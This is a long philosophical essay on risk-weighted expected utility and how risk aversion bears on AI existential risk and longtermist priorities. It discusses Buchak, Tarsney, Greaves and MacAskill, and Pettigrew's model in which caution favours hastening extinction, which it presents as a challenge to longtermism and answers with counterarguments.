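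Buchak also replies that the Allais choices matter because they reveal a kind of reasoning, and that this reasoning can be sound even if the prizes are really further gambles. If they are, people are misapplying the reasoning, and REU should not reproduce their choices.

In Ruth's original choice, treating the much better world as an even chance of 80 and 120 lowered her value for building to 72.9, as calculated earlier. If the world without the system is an even chance of 50 and 120, its average is still 85, but Ruth values it at only 50 + (0.25 × 70) = 67.5, so she now builds. A risk-avoidant person may therefore accept a chance of extinction if the future is uncertain enough without the new system.

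Thoma and Weisberg consider letting people decide how much detail to include when they describe outcomes, since every description has to leave something out. But two people with the same values, probabilities and risk function could then make different choices just because they included different amounts of detail. Someone who uses REU for decisions about AI should at least check whether a more detailed description of the futures on both sides would change the answer.

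### The long-run argument

Ruth's other decisions may matter too. Suppose she can take a gamble with equal chances of gaining 2 units of utility and losing 1. On average it gains half a unit, but Ruth values it at −1 + (0.25 × 3) = −0.25 and turns it down. If she faces the same gamble three times, with independent results, she values taking all three at about 0.09 and accepts. She values taking a hundred at about 41.5, not far below their average total of 50.

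This happens because good and bad luck tend to cancel. The average total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the typical distance from that average grows only with the square root of that number. With enough gambles, doing badly overall becomes so unlikely that even a risk-avoidant person gives it little weight.

Several philosophers have turned this into an argument against REU. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, reconstructs Thoma's version. People make many risky decisions over their lives. If Ruth judges each decision as part of the best plan for the whole series, she will nearly always choose as Daniel does, so her risk function makes little practical difference. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues similarly that, across a series of moral decisions, all but the most risk-averse people would prefer us to consistently choose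 the option with the highest expected value.

Wilkinson agrees with part of this. He proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, and the risk function is continuous, REU also ranks it higher once the choice is repeated enough times. Under resolute choice, Ruth should then pick the option with the higher expected value each time. He finds that sophisticated choice often leads to the same result, at least while many decisions remain.

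But he finds large exceptions. When two options have the same average, a risk-avoidant person prefers the safer one however often the choice repeats. A sophisticated chooser also has to judge her last few decisions almost in isolation.

The number of repetitions needed can also be very large. Wilkinson compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101 people. He writes that someone with r(p) = p² would switch to the gamble after 11 repetitions, but this seems to be an error. Under the REU formula, she values 11 rounds of the gamble at only about 1.1 cures, compared with 11 certain ones, and she would not switch until about 320,000 rounds. The correction strengthens his case, since nobody makes such a choice that many times.

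The most important exception here is for high-stakes choices. Wilkinson argues that however many other decisions Ruth faces, there is some choice with stakes so high that those decisions do not cancel out her caution. Thoma thinks it is enough that REU agrees with expected value in small gambles. Wilkinson replies that a moral theory should be judged above all by the highest-stakes decisions, such as Harry Truman's decision about whether to use nuclear weapons.

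### Why extinction does not average out

Extinction is an especially hard case for the long-run argument. Averaging works because a person who loses one gamble can make up the loss in others, but humanity could not make up for extinction because it would face no further gambles.

Repetition makes extinction more likely. If people took a 10% risk of extinction ten times, with independent results, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 35%. A 1% risk taken a hundred times would leave about a 37% chance of survival. The law of large numbers still applies to the proportion of such gambles that would end badly, but a single bad result is enough to cause extinction.

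A defender of the long-run argument could say that Ruth's choice is one among many smaller and different decisions. Wilkinson has a theorem for mixed series like this, but it adds the same later gambles to both options. Doing so is reasonable when Ruth chooses between charities, but not when one option might leave nobody to make the later decisions or benefit from them.

### Background uncertainty

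Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, gives a related argument that does not require repetition. People who care about the total amount of value in the world are very uncertain how much there already is, because they don't know how many beings exist elsewhere in the universe or how well their lives go. Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominate its rival. As explained earlier, REU never ranks a stochastically dominated option above the one that dominates it, so a risk-avoidant person would then have to agree with an expected utility maximiser.

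Tarsney's example is a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. If we ignore the background, neither the gamble nor doing nothing dominates the other, because the gamble brings both a chance of a gain and a chance of a loss.

For any level of total value, the gamble can raise the world to that level if the background is up to two units short and the gamble succeeds. It can lower the world below that level if the background is less than one unit above and the gamble fails. Success and failure are equally likely, but the range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide. So the gamble improves the chance of reaching each level if the background is spread out enough that neighbouring amounts are about equally likely. This condition is met if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within a range of three units.

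The result depends on four conditions:

- **Independence:** the background value does not depend on which option the person chooses, or on how it turns out.
- **Additivity:** total value is the background value plus the value her choice produces.
- **Large tails:** the probability of more and more extreme background values does not fall faster than exponentially. An ordinary bell curve fails this condition.
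- **Wide spread:** the background uncertainty is large compared to what is at stake in the choice.

The needed spread can be modest when the stakes are small. Tarsney imagines someone who is 95% sure that the background value lies within 500 lives of its central estimate. Suppose a gamble has a 50% chance of causing one death and some smaller chance of saving two people. Its expected value is positive if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it stochastically dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%, which leaves almost no room for risk aversion.

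Attitudes to risk have more room to affect the choice when the benefit is large and unlikely. If the possible benefit is 2,000 lives, the expected value is positive once its probability passes 0.025%, but dominance requires about 0.3%, twelve times as high. This gap matters for projects with only a tiny chance of preventing extinction. Tarsney estimates that such a project can dominate saving one life only if its chance of success is greater than roughly one divided by the spread of the background, measured in lives. With a spread of a billion lives, that is about one in a billion. Below the threshold, dominance does not require anyone to choose the project, though someone with a particular risk function still might. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an REU maximiser will give up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, if her utilities have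 no upper or lower limit and her risk function always rises.

### Whether the conditions hold for extinction

The spread has to be far larger for Ruth's original choice. If her background uncertainty has the same shape as in Tarsney's example, building dominates only if her 95% range for the value of everything other than humanity's future extends about 340 units on either side of the central estimate. That is more than three times the difference between extinction and the much better world, which is 100 units.

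That is possible if she cares about all value everywhere. Tarsney argues that there is no known upper limit on the size of the universe, and that giving any credence to a large-tailed distribution gives a person's overall uncertainty large tails too. He suggests a spread of at least a billion lives, and perhaps much more. A billion lives is less than the number of people alive today, so Ruth would need the much larger spread that he thinks may be justified.

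Independence is harder to satisfy. Much of our uncertainty about future value concerns what will happen to humanity, and extinction would settle it, so that uncertainty is part of the gamble rather than its background. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about the past and about places that humans will never affect. Even this might not be fully independent of the gamble. For example, if AI tends to destroy the civilisations that build it, a catastrophe here would be evidence of catastrophes elsewhere.

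Whether additivity holds depends on what the decision-maker values. Someone who wants to maximise total welfare can add distant lives to human ones. If her background uncertainty is wide enough and independent enough, her risk function no longer affects her decision, and she should build. Someone who cares specifically about the survival of humanity, or about the people now alive, cannot offset their loss with good lives in another galaxy. Her relevant background is much smaller and extinction would remove most of it, so Tarsney's result gives her little reason to be less cautious.

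## The argument that risk aversion makes preventing extinction more urgent

If it is rational to give the worst outcomes extra weight, it seems to follow that cautious people should try especially hard to prevent human extinction. The argument has three premises:

1. Extinction is among the worst things that could happen.
2. Lowering the chance of extinction therefore improves the worst part of the gamble that humanity faces.
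3. Risk-avoidant people value an improvement most when it comes in the worst part of a gamble.

Daniel and Ruth both want to prevent extinction. The conclusion is that Ruth should have more reason than Daniel to choose work against extinction over another project that adds just as much expected utility.

### Greaves and MacAskill's version

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2019), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill used this argument to defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our choices today is how they affect the far future. They were answering the objection that cautious people might be expected to prefer projects that help people now, such as handing out bed nets against malaria. Those projects usually have a high chance of doing a modest amount of good, while projects to protect the far future usually have a tiny chance of doing an enormous amount.

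Greaves and MacAskill reply that the effect of risk aversion depends on what people are cautious about. Someone who mainly dislikes the risk that her own donation achieves nothing has a reason to prefer bed nets. But risk aversion about welfare usually means caution about the total amount of welfare in the world. They argue that this kind of caution makes it more important to avoid a very low total, such as the one that would result from extinction soon, than to add to an already high one. They say that REU theory has the same implications.

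They find maximin implausible, but think it would also support their view, because the worst outcome of any option is one where most of the long-run future is terrible or has little value. This argument supports strong longtermism more than it supports preventing extinction. If a future of endless misery is possible and worse than extinction, someone who follows maximin will try to rule out the misery and ignore the chance of extinction.

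When Greaves and MacAskill (2021) revised the paper, they kept a shorter version of the main claim, that the far-future projects they discuss reduce catastrophic risks and that risk aversion generally strengthens the case for reducing them. Their discussion of risk aversion no longer mentions maximin. They add in a footnote that, for their purposes, it doesn't matter whether we represent risk aversion by diminishing marginal utility or by a risk function.

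It does matter for how urgent extinction becomes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction, and that total welfare will be 100 if humanity dies out and 10,000 if it survives. A safety project would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. An aid project would add one unit of welfare whatever happens. With these invented numbers, the safety project is better by the following factors:

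| How the person values total welfare | Value of the safety project relative to the aid project |
|---|---|
| By its expected amount | 99 times |
| With diminishing marginal utility (the logarithm of total welfare) | 42 times |
| With r(p) = p² | 179 times |

The safety project does better than the aid project in every row, which is all that Greaves and MacAskill's argument requires. But diminishing marginal utility reduces its advantage, because the aid project also helps in the world where humanity dies out, and an extra unit of welfare is worth a hundred times as much there. If the aid project helped only when humanity survived, and added the same amount on average, the factor in the second row would rise to about 460. That case is closer to Greaves and MacAskill's comparison, since they imagine handing out bed nets in a world where extinction is very far off.

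Ruth's risk function increases the safety project's lead in both versions, but only moderately, because squaring never gives a small change in probability more than twice its ordinary weight. So if a project would be worthless or nearly worthless to Daniel, Ruth's extra caution won't make it a priority.

### Buchak's three programmes

In a 2019 lecture at the Global Priorities Institute and a later article, Buchak isolated the effect of risk attitudes by comparing three kinds of programme that all add the same amount of expected utility.

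A *steady increase* programme, such as a health charity, is almost certain to make the world slightly better. *Existential insurance* lowers the small chance of something terrible, as campaigns against nuclear war try to do. An *existential lottery ticket* raises the small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies.

In the article's example, the terrible event has a utility of −100, the neutral outcome 0 and the wonderful event 100. Buchak leaves the chances of the two extreme events open. If each has a 5% chance, again purely as an illustration, the expected utility of the world without any programme is 0. Ruth values it at −100 + (0.95² × 100) + (0.05² × 100) = −9.5. Each programme then adds 1 unit of expected utility in its own way:

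| Programme | What it changes | Gain with r(p) = p | Gain with r(p) = p² | Gain with r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady increase | Adds about 1.11 to the neutral outcome | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Existential insurance | Cuts the chance of the terrible event from 5% to 4% | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Existential lottery | Raises the chance of the wonderful event from 5% to 6% | 1.00 | 0.11 | 2.13 |

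Insurance raises the chance of avoiding the terrible event from 95% to 96%. Ruth's weight on that chance rises from 0.9025 to 0.9216, and multiplying the difference by the 100-unit gap between the outcomes gives a gain of 1.91. The lottery ticket raises her weight on the wonderful event from 0.0025 to 0.0036, a gain of 0.11. Both programmes move one percentage point of probability across a gap of the same size, but Ruth values the insurance about 17 times as highly.

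Risk-inclined people, like the one in the last column, have the opposite ranking. Buchak points out that the steady programme therefore comes second for both kinds of people. Caution about how the world goes favours insurance, which is surprising because many people think that caution favours the charity that is sure to help.

These results depend on the three programmes being equally good on average, and real ones rarely are. Ruth would still choose a health charity here if its expected utility were three times that of an insurance programme. Buchak also assumes that no outcome is infinitely good or bad. She notes that the present world already contains much poverty and early death. We need a moral theory that adds up harms and benefits across people to say that nuclear war would be much worse than this.

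### AI projects as insurance and as lottery tickets

If losing control of AI could lead to extinction, work that lowers the chance of losing control is existential insurance. Speeding up AI for a small chance of a vast gain, such as the end of disease and ageing, is an existential lottery ticket. On the invented numbers above, Daniel would be indifferent between a safety project that cuts the chance of extinction by one percentage point and a faster AI programme that adds one percentage point to the chance of the vast gain, but Ruth would strongly prefer the safety project.

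Speeding up AI might also make it harder to control. Suppose a faster programme raises the chance of the vast gain from 5% to 6%, but raises the chance of extinction from 5% to 5.5%. Daniel would support the faster programme because it adds half a unit of expected utility, while Ruth would oppose it because it lowers her REU by 0.84.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) raises the possibility that a few people with exceptionally low risk aversion will decide whether to deploy transformative AI. It models risk aversion as diminishing marginal utility rather than with a risk function, but the concern applies to both approaches, because people less cautious than Ruth will find a small chance of a very large gain from AI more attractive than she does.

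Many projects could both reduce the chance of extinction and raise the chance of the vast gain. Research that makes AI systems more reliable, for example, might prevent a loss of control and also help people to get the vast gain. If it cut the chance of extinction by half a percentage point and raised the chance of the vast gain by the same amount, Ruth would value it at about 1.00, as much as the steady programme, and about 0.95 of that would come from the lower chance of extinction.

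Faster AI development could also be insurance, because an advanced system might help to stop an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone. Ruth would then need to know whether faster development raises or lowers the total chance of extinction from all causes. Two risk-avoidant people could still disagree about how fast to go if one thinks AI is the main danger and the other thinks it is the main protection.

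The same project can also be insurance for one person and a lottery ticket for another, because they disagree about probabilities. Suppose a pessimist thinks that extinction has a 95% chance and that the only alternative is the neutral outcome. For her, survival is the unlikely good result. If she shares Ruth's risk function, she values a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction at 0.11, the same as Ruth values the lottery ticket.

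With r(p) = p², risk aversion gives extra weight to a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction only while that chance is below about 50%. Above that level, a risk-avoidant person has less reason than an expected utility maximiser to prefer safety work to a steady programme that helps in every outcome. Hinton and Musk put the risk at 10% to 20%, well below that level, but Yampolskiy puts it close to 100%. If his estimate is right, risk aversion weakens the case for working to prevent extinction, which then has to rest on how much better survival would be.

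### When extinction is bad because of what it prevents

The argument assumes that extinction is among the worst outcomes, but people disagree about why. Some think extinction would be terrible in itself, while others think it would be bad mainly because many good lives would never happen. This difference doesn't itself matter in REU theory, since only the order of the outcomes and the gaps between them affect a choice. But it does matter how likely the lost good was to begin with.

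Greaves and MacAskill (2019) suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants could cut the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 0.001 percentage points, and that the expected number of future people is at least a quadrillion. On those assumptions, giving $10,000 to AI safety does as much good in expectation as saving 100,000 lives, while spending it on bed nets saves about three.

One way to reach a quadrillion is to give humanity a 1% chance of lasting another billion years. If nearly all the value of the future depends on that 1% chance, the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is mostly a small chance of a very large gain. With r(p) = p², a small increase in a 1% chance gets only about a fiftieth of the weight it has under expected utility. Ruth would therefore value the $10,000 donation at about 2,000 lives. She would still choose AI safety over bed nets, but by a much smaller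 margin than Daniel.

A model from Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, lets us compare the two parts of such a donation. It measures utility in years of extremely happy human life. If we leave out a very unlikely future of mass misery, the model has three outcomes, with probabilities and utilities that Pettigrew assumes for the sake of argument:

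| Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction within a century | 1% | 10 thousand |
| A middling future | About 99% | 100 billion |
| A very long and happy future | 1 in 100,000 | 10 billion billion |

Extinction has positive utility here, so it is bad only in comparison with the futures it would prevent. Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and raises the chances of the other two outcomes in proportion. Expected utility rises by about a billion units. Roughly 99.9% of that increase comes from the very long and happy future, although that future almost certainly won't happen.

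Ruth gives extra weight to the middling future, as the argument predicts, so the part of the gain that comes from it roughly doubles, from one million units to two million. But the part that comes from the very long and happy future shrinks from a billion units to about 20,000. Pettigrew compares the donation to saving a hundred young children, which would add at most about 7,000 units. The donation is about 144,000 times better than that for Daniel and about 290 times better for Ruth.

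A broader model by Laura Duffy, in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, suggests something similar. Duffy used REU to compare charities that work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare, with their cost-effectiveness rounded to powers of ten. The best existential-risk project's lead over malaria nets fell from four powers of ten without risk aversion to three with moderate risk aversion. The other three existential-risk projects also lost one power of ten relative to the nets. The rounding makes the size of the drop uncertain, but the results show no sign that REU increased the projects' lead.

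In Duffy's model, bad outcomes other than extinction can also get extra weight. Campaigns to free hens from cages kept their score under REU because, she explains, hens are probably already suffering on a very large scale. If a person counts that suffering, projects that relieve it also improve the worst states of the world, so risk aversion favours them for the same reason it favours preventing extinction.

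On *person-affecting* views, roughly, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for someone. People who never exist are not worse off, so on these views the loss of future lives doesn't make extinction worse. Extinction is bad mainly because of what happens to people who are already alive. That could still be a very great harm, for instance if an AI system killed everyone. But it is far smaller than the loss of a quadrillion lives, and Ruth's risk function at most doubles the weight on preventing it.

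Greaves and MacAskill (2021) offer a partial answer for AI. They argue that a badly designed superintelligence might shape a future that still has a large population, and that on most person-affecting views it would be a serious loss if those people's lives went worse than they could have. That gives a cautious person a reason to work on AI safety even if she doesn't mind that future people might never exist. But it is a reason to make future people's lives better, and doesn't show that preventing extinction is more urgent.

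### When extinction is not the worst outcome

A future in which people survive could also be worse than extinction, for instance under a lasting and very cruel tyranny. This is a more serious problem for the argument, because reducing the chance of extinction might raise the chance of such a future, and a risk-avoidant person gives the most extra weight to the worst outcomes. Whether she should still try to prevent extinction, or should even prefer extinction, depends on how likely and how bad such a future would be.

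## Futures worse than extinction and the reversal of the argument

The three-outcome version of Pettigrew's model leaves out a fourth future, in which humanity survives for a very long time in misery. Once we include it, even a moderately cautious person who accepts his other assumptions should rank preventing extinction below doing nothing, and should prefer extinction to become slightly more likely.

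Pettigrew offers this as a challenge to longtermism rather than as advice. He hopes the paper will not change where anyone donates, and admits he does not know what to conclude from it.

### Four futures and two charities

In Pettigrew's model, a donor can keep her money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund works to prevent extinction. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The donor faces four possible futures, with utility again measured in years of extremely happy human life:

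| Future | Probability if she keeps the money | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: ten billion people at a time, for a billion years | 1 in 100,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| Middling: either shorter and happy, or long and mediocre | About 99% | 10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 1 in 100 | 10⁴ |
| Long and miserable: ten billion people at a time, for a billion years | 1 in 10 million | −10¹⁹ |

Pettigrew suggests that the miserable future could be a lasting tyranny in which a small oligarchy enslaves everyone else. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good, so the two extreme utilities are equal in size but opposite in sign. To accommodate longtermists' optimism about progress, he makes the happy future a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

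A donation to the Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a donation to the Foundation raises it by the same amount. (Pettigrew's prose gives the change as 1 in 10,000, but his formulas use 1 in 100,000.) The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion. A donation to the Fund also makes the miserable future more likely, because that future requires people to survive.

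Safety work might also increase the chance of misery more directly. Cardiff University's *Choosing a future for humanity* (2021) compares AI safety research to experiments that make viruses more dangerous to prepare for them. Researchers who imagine horrific uses of AI to guard against them might give someone else a blueprint.

An expected utility maximiser should still give to the Fund, which adds about a billion units. But Pettigrew finds that the ranking reverses for anyone whose risk function is r(p) = pᵏ with k of 1.5 or more. The Foundation then comes first, keeping the money second and the Fund last. Someone with k = 1.5 would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird at about 35 species, which Pettigrew considers moderate caution. Ruth, whose k is 2, would value it at 25. (Pettigrew also argues that incautious people should accept the same ranking, because other people's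 attitudes to risk count too.)

### Why the ranking reverses

We can split the effect of a donation to the Fund into three parts. These figures follow from Pettigrew's inputs and are in millions of units:

| Source of the change | k = 1 (Daniel) | k = 1.5 | k = 2 (Ruth) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +4.8 | +0.02 |
| Middling future more likely | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
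| Long miserable future more likely | −10.1 | −15.2 | −20.2 |
| Total | +1,001 | −8.9 | −18.2 |

The loss from misery only doubles between the first column and the last, but the gain from happiness almost disappears, because a convex risk function gives very different weights to small chances of the best and worst outcomes. With k = 1.5, the weight on the happy future is its probability raised to the power 1.5, which turns 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 32 million. The weight on the miserable future is about 1.5 times its probability, or 1 in 6.7 million. The miserable future therefore gets almost five times the weight of the happy one, despite being a hundred times less likely.

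Pettigrew does not give the exact value of k at which the ranking reverses, but we can derive it. Let p be the probability of the happy future and s the probability of the miserable one. Suppose the donation raises both by a small fraction d.

1. The weight on the happy future is pᵏ, and the donation raises it by about k × d × pᵏ.
2. The weight on avoiding misery is (1 − s)ᵏ. As long as s is small, the donation lowers it by about k × d × s.
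3. The happy future is as far above extinction as the miserable one is below it, to a very close approximation. If we ignore the middling future, the donation therefore does more good than harm when pᵏ is greater than s.
4. The ranking reverses where pᵏ = s, which is at k = ln(s) / ln(p).

With Pettigrew's probabilities, this gives a turning point of k = ln(10⁻⁷) / ln(10⁻⁵) = 7/5 = 1.4. Including the middling future raises it to 1.41.

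### What Pettigrew tested

Pettigrew checks whether the result holds when he changes his numbers. He tries every possible starting chance of extinction, and the Foundation still beats the Fund for k of 1.5 or more. He also varies how much a donation changes that chance, with the same result. These tests make little difference because neither the chance of extinction nor the size of the donation's effect appears in the derivation's comparison between pᵏ and s.

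The ranking is more sensitive to the value of the happy future. Someone might think that great art and science make a happy world better than its pleasures alone would, while their absence makes a miserable world no worse. Pettigrew says that at k = 1.5 the usual ranking returns once such goods multiply the happy future's utility by more than about 2.5, but that at k = 1.6 a factor of 8 is not enough. Solving his equations gives break-even factors of about 2.9 at k = 1.5 and 9 at k = 1.6. Ruth would need a factor of about 900 to return to the usual ranking.

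In another test, Pettigrew lets both charities spend some of their money on improving survivors' future. This makes the happy future about twice as likely and the miserable one less likely by a factor of n. As n increases, the Fund overtakes the Foundation almost immediately at k = 1.5, but only when n is nearly 5 at k = 1.7. At k = 2, the Foundation is still ahead when n is 9. Pettigrew acknowledges that the result is less robust here.

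### How likely the happy future is

In all of these tests, the long happy future remains very unlikely. If we make it more likely but keep it a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, the turning point rises quickly:

| Chance of long happy future | Chance of long miserable future | Value of k at which the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.7 |
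| 10% | 0.1% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 7.7 |

In the last row, only an extraordinarily cautious person would oppose preventing extinction. With k = 7.7, she would value an even chance of seeing 100 new species of bird at less than half a species. Ruth supports preventing extinction in the last two rows. With this hundredfold ratio, she would support it whenever the happy future has a chance above about 1%.

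So the reversal depends on the happy future being very unlikely as well as on the donor being cautious. Pettigrew assumes that its chance is 1 in 100,000, and someone who thinks humanity will probably flourish if it survives the next century has no reason to accept that figure. But many arguments for longtermism rely on small chances of enormous value, and people who make those arguments can't easily dismiss his figure as too low.

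The result also depends on the middling future, which has a probability of about 99%. Its utility of 10¹¹ equals only one decade of extreme happiness for ten billion people. If that future lasts a billion years with the same population, an average year of life in it is worth a hundred-millionth of an extremely happy one.

That seems low for a future that is supposed to be fairly good, and Pettigrew's tests never raise this figure by itself. If the figure were slightly more than ten times as high, Ruth would support the Fund even with his original probabilities. She would also support it if the chance of misery were below about 1 in 100 million. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* makes the general point that the priority we give to preventing extinction may depend on exactly how good survival would be, not just on whether it would be good.

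Suppose that, in an AI case with more ordinary probabilities, extinction has a 10% chance and a utility of 0, a very good future has a utility of 100, and a lasting tyranny has a utility of −100. These numbers are invented for illustration. A safety project slightly lowers the chance of extinction and raises the chances of the other two futures in proportion.

Daniel would support the project unless the chance of tyranny exceeded 45%, the point above which tyranny would be more likely than the good future. Ruth would stop supporting it at about 41%. If the tyranny were ten times as bad, with a utility of −1,000, the two thresholds would fall to about 8.2% and 7.4%. In this example, the severity of the tyranny matters much more than the difference between Ruth's and Daniel's attitudes to risk.

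### Improving the future instead

Even if avoiding misery is the top priority, it does not follow that anyone should try to bring about extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest working directly against things that could make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming.

For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to shift that probability to middling and happy futures than to extinction. This holds for every attitude to risk, because the first option stochastically dominates the second. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that the first option seems more feasible and could also help people who are alive now.

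This reply is strong on Pettigrew's own numbers. A donation to the Foundation lowers the chance of misery by only about one in a trillion. For Ruth, a project that turned misery into a middling future would be at least as good as that donation if it cut the chance of misery by 0.001 per cent of its present level. That seems a modest requirement, since Pettigrew assumes that the same donation could change the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent of its present level.

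A similar calculation applies to projects that both prevent extinction and improve the future. If the Fund's work also made misery about a thousandth of one per cent less likely, that would cancel the harm Ruth sees in it. Research that helps people keep control of AI might do this, if losing control could lead to either extinction or lasting misery. But Ruth would still rank a project that only prevents extinction below doing nothing, so the reply does not fully restore the original argument.

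Pettigrew's test of improving the future does not conflict with this, although the Foundation ranks higher at k = 2 even when misery becomes nine times less likely. The test compares two charities that both improve the future, to determine whether the donor should also raise or lower the chance of extinction. Ruth could prefer either charity to keeping her money.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider the objection that threats such as totalitarianism are hard to eliminate because they could return at any time in a very long future. But there is some reason to think improvements could last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that artificial general intelligence could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Unlike human officials, AI systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals had not changed.

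The paper's proposals include spreading power within the institutions that govern such AI, and requiring governments to reauthorise major laws and treaties periodically. A dictator could use the same technology to make a tyranny permanent. This possibility makes the miserable future more likely, but it also gives people something specific to prevent.

Attempts to hasten extinction could also increase the chance of misery. Pettigrew stipulates that the Foundation's methods are peaceful, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that any peaceful method exists, because it would require everyone to stop having children. They argue that the realistic methods would involve violence or environmental destruction and leave any survivors in a worse world. Advanced AI might disempower people without killing them, in which case the Foundation's donors would have made the future they most fear more likely.

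### Waiting to learn more

Another common reply is that extinction is irreversible, so people should at least wait until they know more about the future. They might also develop the ability to prevent suffering elsewhere. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the case for hastening extinction, but they show that REU can weaken this reply.

One thought experiment involves two planets, ours and one that humans cannot yet reach. There is a 30% chance that the civilisations on both would become dystopias, with a utility of −100 each, and a 70% chance that both would become utopias, with a utility of 100 each. An extinct planet has a utility of 0. With r(p) = p², each planet's future has an REU of −2, so a person this risk-avoidant would prefer that neither civilisation continued.

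Suppose humanity can end itself now or wait. If it waits, it has an even chance of developing the technology to prevent civilisation on the other planet. If it succeeds, it will prevent that civilisation and end itself. Otherwise, it will end only itself. Ending now has an REU of −2, since the other planet's future remains a gamble. Waiting has an REU of −15.5.

This is strange, because waiting can only add an option that the person would want to use. It happens because the 50% chance of a neutral result cuts the weight on the utopia by three-quarters, from 0.49 to 0.1225, but cuts the weight on the dystopia by less than half, from 0.51 to 0.2775.

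Ruth's willingness to pay to avoid free information has a similar cause. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh consider the example of a new ability harder to excuse, because an ability cannot mislead anyone as new information might. They leave open whether the example is reason enough to abandon REU.

### What the verdict counts against

Someone who finds the case for hastening extinction absurd has to reject at least one of its premises. Pettigrew sets out the argument in roughly this way:

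1. The morally correct choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given certain attitudes of yours and certain attitudes set by morality.
2. The correct decision theory is REU.
3. In moral decisions, you should use your own probabilities and risk function, if they are reasonable, with utilities that measure moral goodness.
4. Given the present evidence, a moderately risk-avoidant person who does this will favour the Foundation.

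The verdict might count against the second premise. Part of the case for REU is that it makes sense of ordinary caution, but ordinary cautious people do not want humanity to end because of a 1 in 10 million chance of misery. Ruth's position is more extreme than her choice of charity suggests, because she values the future without any donation at about −1.9 trillion units and certain extinction within a century at 10,000, so she would prefer extinction. If a theory permits that preference, that is some reason to doubt the theory, or at least to doubt that r(p) = p² is a reasonable risk function for tiny probabilities.

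But expected utility theory also has unattractive implications here. Daniel must still prefer donating to the Fund over saving 14 million children for certain. He would also want to hasten extinction if the miserable future were slightly more than a hundred times as bad as the happy one is good. So replacing REU with expected utility does not remove the problem, although misery would have to be much worse or more likely for the problem to arise.

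One can also keep REU as a theory of personal choice and reject the third premise. A person may be free to be cautious about her own life without being free to use the same risk function when deciding whether humanity should continue. Pettigrew recognises that some people will think a different decision theory governs moral choice. They would still have to explain why the difference between personal and moral choices matters here.

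The verdict might instead count against the utilities in the fourth premise. Pettigrew measures the goodness of a future by adding up human pleasure and subtracting human pain. He predicts in his abstract that many readers will reject either this account of goodness or the consequentialism behind the argument, but he remains agnostic.

Changing the account of goodness does not always weaken the case for the Foundation. Pettigrew considers counting the experiences of animals and digital minds. If this multiplied every utility by the same factor, nothing would change. If it made the utilities of long futures more extreme but left the utility of extinction the same, the case for the Foundation would become stronger. Counting animals might also make a long future more likely to be bad overall, since the number of farm animals has grown enormously while their average welfare has fallen.

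The usual ranking could be restored if the existence of intelligent beings were good in itself, even when they suffer, because this would add value to every future in which people survive. Pettigrew doubts that existence has this kind of value. He thinks we value human existence because of what people can do, such as making art and caring for each other, and in the miserable future they never do these things.

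He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that people want humanity to continue, or that we owe it to past generations. He thinks most people want humanity to continue only if its future is good on balance. The miserable future would therefore frustrate their wishes, and counting those wishes would make it even worse.

Pettigrew assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good. This is also open to question, since present human experience may suggest that pain can be far more intense. *Beyond Existential Risk* offers an evolutionary explanation: an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes, but cannot gain nearly as much in that time. Future beings with a different history might be capable of joy at least as great as the worst suffering. If so, his assumption may be fair for the distant future even if it is too optimistic about people now.

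On what the paper calls a bounded view, there is a limit to how good the world can be, and a peaceful, prosperous world of a hundred billion happy people might already be close to it. It is much harder to believe in a limit on how bad the world can be, because ten times as many people in torment seems far worse. If only goodness has a limit, even a minuscule chance that someone fills the reachable universe with suffering could make the expected value of survival negative. An expected utility maximiser would then face Pettigrew's conclusion even without risk aversion.

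### Futures between the extremes

Pettigrew groups all futures between extinction and a billion years of happiness into one middling future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that likely futures may divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He has also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

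*Beyond Existential Risk* examines a more precise version of Bostrom's suggestion, which it calls Dichotomy. On this view, the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or some very high value, and nothing we do can change that. If that were true, the only important way to improve the future would be to make a high-value future more likely. Pettigrew's model violates Dichotomy because it includes a future with enormous negative value.

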